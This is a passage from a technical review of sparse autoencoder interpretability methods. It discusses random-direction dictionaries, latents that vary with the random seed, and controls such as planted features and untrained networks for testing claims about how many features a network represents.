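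Sarkar and Deka suggest a more demanding test for future work, which would probe for individual SAE latents. Their theory predicts that a student of width 128 keeps the 3,446 most important latents and loses the rest. If probe accuracy instead declined gradually from the most important latents to the least, there would be no sharp limit on the number of features.

### Dictionaries with random directions

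Such a test would still assume that the latents correspond to the teacher's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show why standard evaluations are weak evidence of that correspondence. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with restricted versions. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. Another could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. A third kept its encoder fixed, so random projections determined which inputs activated which latents.

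The table gives the results for one type of SAE at layer 12, with about 160 active latents. The probing score is the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single latent, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing related facts.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
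| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also described latents kept near their random starting values about as accurately as ordinary ones, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these evaluations cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

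The claim that the restricted versions match ordinary SAEs is somewhat too strong. Across layers and models, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The version kept near its random start can also still align closely with features. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can rotate until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the limit of 0.8. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. The dictionary with fully fixed directions is the cleaner comparison. It does much worse than a trained one on explained variance and editing, but nearly as well on probing.

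These dictionaries are a serious problem for any critical width calculated from SAE counts, because the formula, $k\ln(n/k)$, gives almost the same width for trained and random dictionaries. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, of which 0.1% were dead after ordinary training and 0.5% with fixed random directions. With 160 active latents, the critical width is about 981 for the trained dictionary and 980 for the random one. The result also depends on the number of active latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with between 80 and 320, which gives critical widths from about 550 to 1,740 for the same layer of the same model.

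### Latents that change with the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Two Pythia-160M SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them, and two Llama 3 8B SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

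The dictionary for the larger model was also four times the size, so the comparison doesn't establish that larger models have less identifiable features. On Pythia-160M alone, the overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active latents. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these latents had convincing descriptions, so a researcher who trained only one SAE would have no obvious reason to distrust them.

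In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent had a close match in the others. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

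SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents were much less stable than those that penalize the sum of activations, in which only 0.3% to 0.6% of latents were unstable. Sarkar and Deka used the second type, so their dictionaries would probably look similar with another seed. This would not make the critical width more trustworthy, because the same penalty would produce much the same count each time.

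The directions of unstable latents differ between SAEs, but the subspaces they span are similar, so these latents are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though different SAEs found similar low-dimensional subspaces.

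The instability here arose with 20 separate one-dimensional features crowded into a plane. The feature hypothesis could also explain instability, since an SAE could represent a single feature that spans a plane with many different sets of directions. Researchers can therefore use instability to find where to look, but not to decide between the hypotheses.

### Controls for a better experiment

Planting known features in artificial data is the most direct way to test an SAE, because the researcher knows which features it should find. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Sarkar and Deka's formula gives a critical width of about 102 for these numbers, so the artificial layer is close to the limit. When all the features were equally frequent, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types explained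 about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these recovered only three.

One SAE succeeded on the same data, so crowding did not make the features unrecoverable, and the other SAEs failed because of their own limitations. In a second version, feature frequencies varied over more than four orders of magnitude, which is closer to real text. The most successful type recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A count of live latents may therefore be a poor estimate of $n$ even when the SAE reconstructs the activations well. Sarkar and Deka could test their own pipeline by planting known numbers of features in 1,024 dimensions and checking whether their SAE returns the right $n$ and $k$.

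Untrained networks are a useful control for comparisons across model sizes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They asked a language model to describe the latents and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. Scores rose with model size in both.

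Larger networks appeared to have clearer features even when they were untrained, so scoring only trained models could mislead a researcher testing the size hypothesis. Heap and colleagues suspect that the cause is dictionary size, which grew in proportion to width, because larger dictionaries have more specific latents that are easier to describe.

The variety of tokens that latents respond to and the stability of latents across seeds did separate trained networks from random ones. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, whereas in trained networks they responded to a wider variety in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a large share of GPT-2's latents were stable across seeds, and that this share collapsed when they randomised the model's weights. An experiment on width could report both measurements at every size, alongside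 those for an untrained model of the same shape.

Any estimate made with an SAE should also be repeated at several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. If $n$ keeps growing with the dictionary, it is only a lower limit on the number of features an SAE could find, and reporting a single critical width is misleading. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial remedy for seed dependence. They pooled latents from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them as the starting point for a brief training run. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

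Interventions test whether the network uses a feature. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength, and claims near the top of their scale require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. But an intervention also needs a random control, because dictionaries kept close to their random initialization did as well as trained ones on the editing test. That test trains a mask to choose which latents to change, and with tens of thousands of latents, some combination may work even if no single latent corresponds to a feature.

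A researcher could also reduce the crowding directly, by subtracting the contributions of some active features from the activation vector. If fifty features are active at width 1,024, removing half of them should lower the interference on the rest from 0.22 to 0.16, as much as doubling the width would. If a feature then becomes easier to read, crowding was at least part of the problem. A circle representing the days of the week would still need two coordinates, no matter how many other features the researcher removed. As a control, the researcher could subtract random vectors of the same length, which should make the readings worse.
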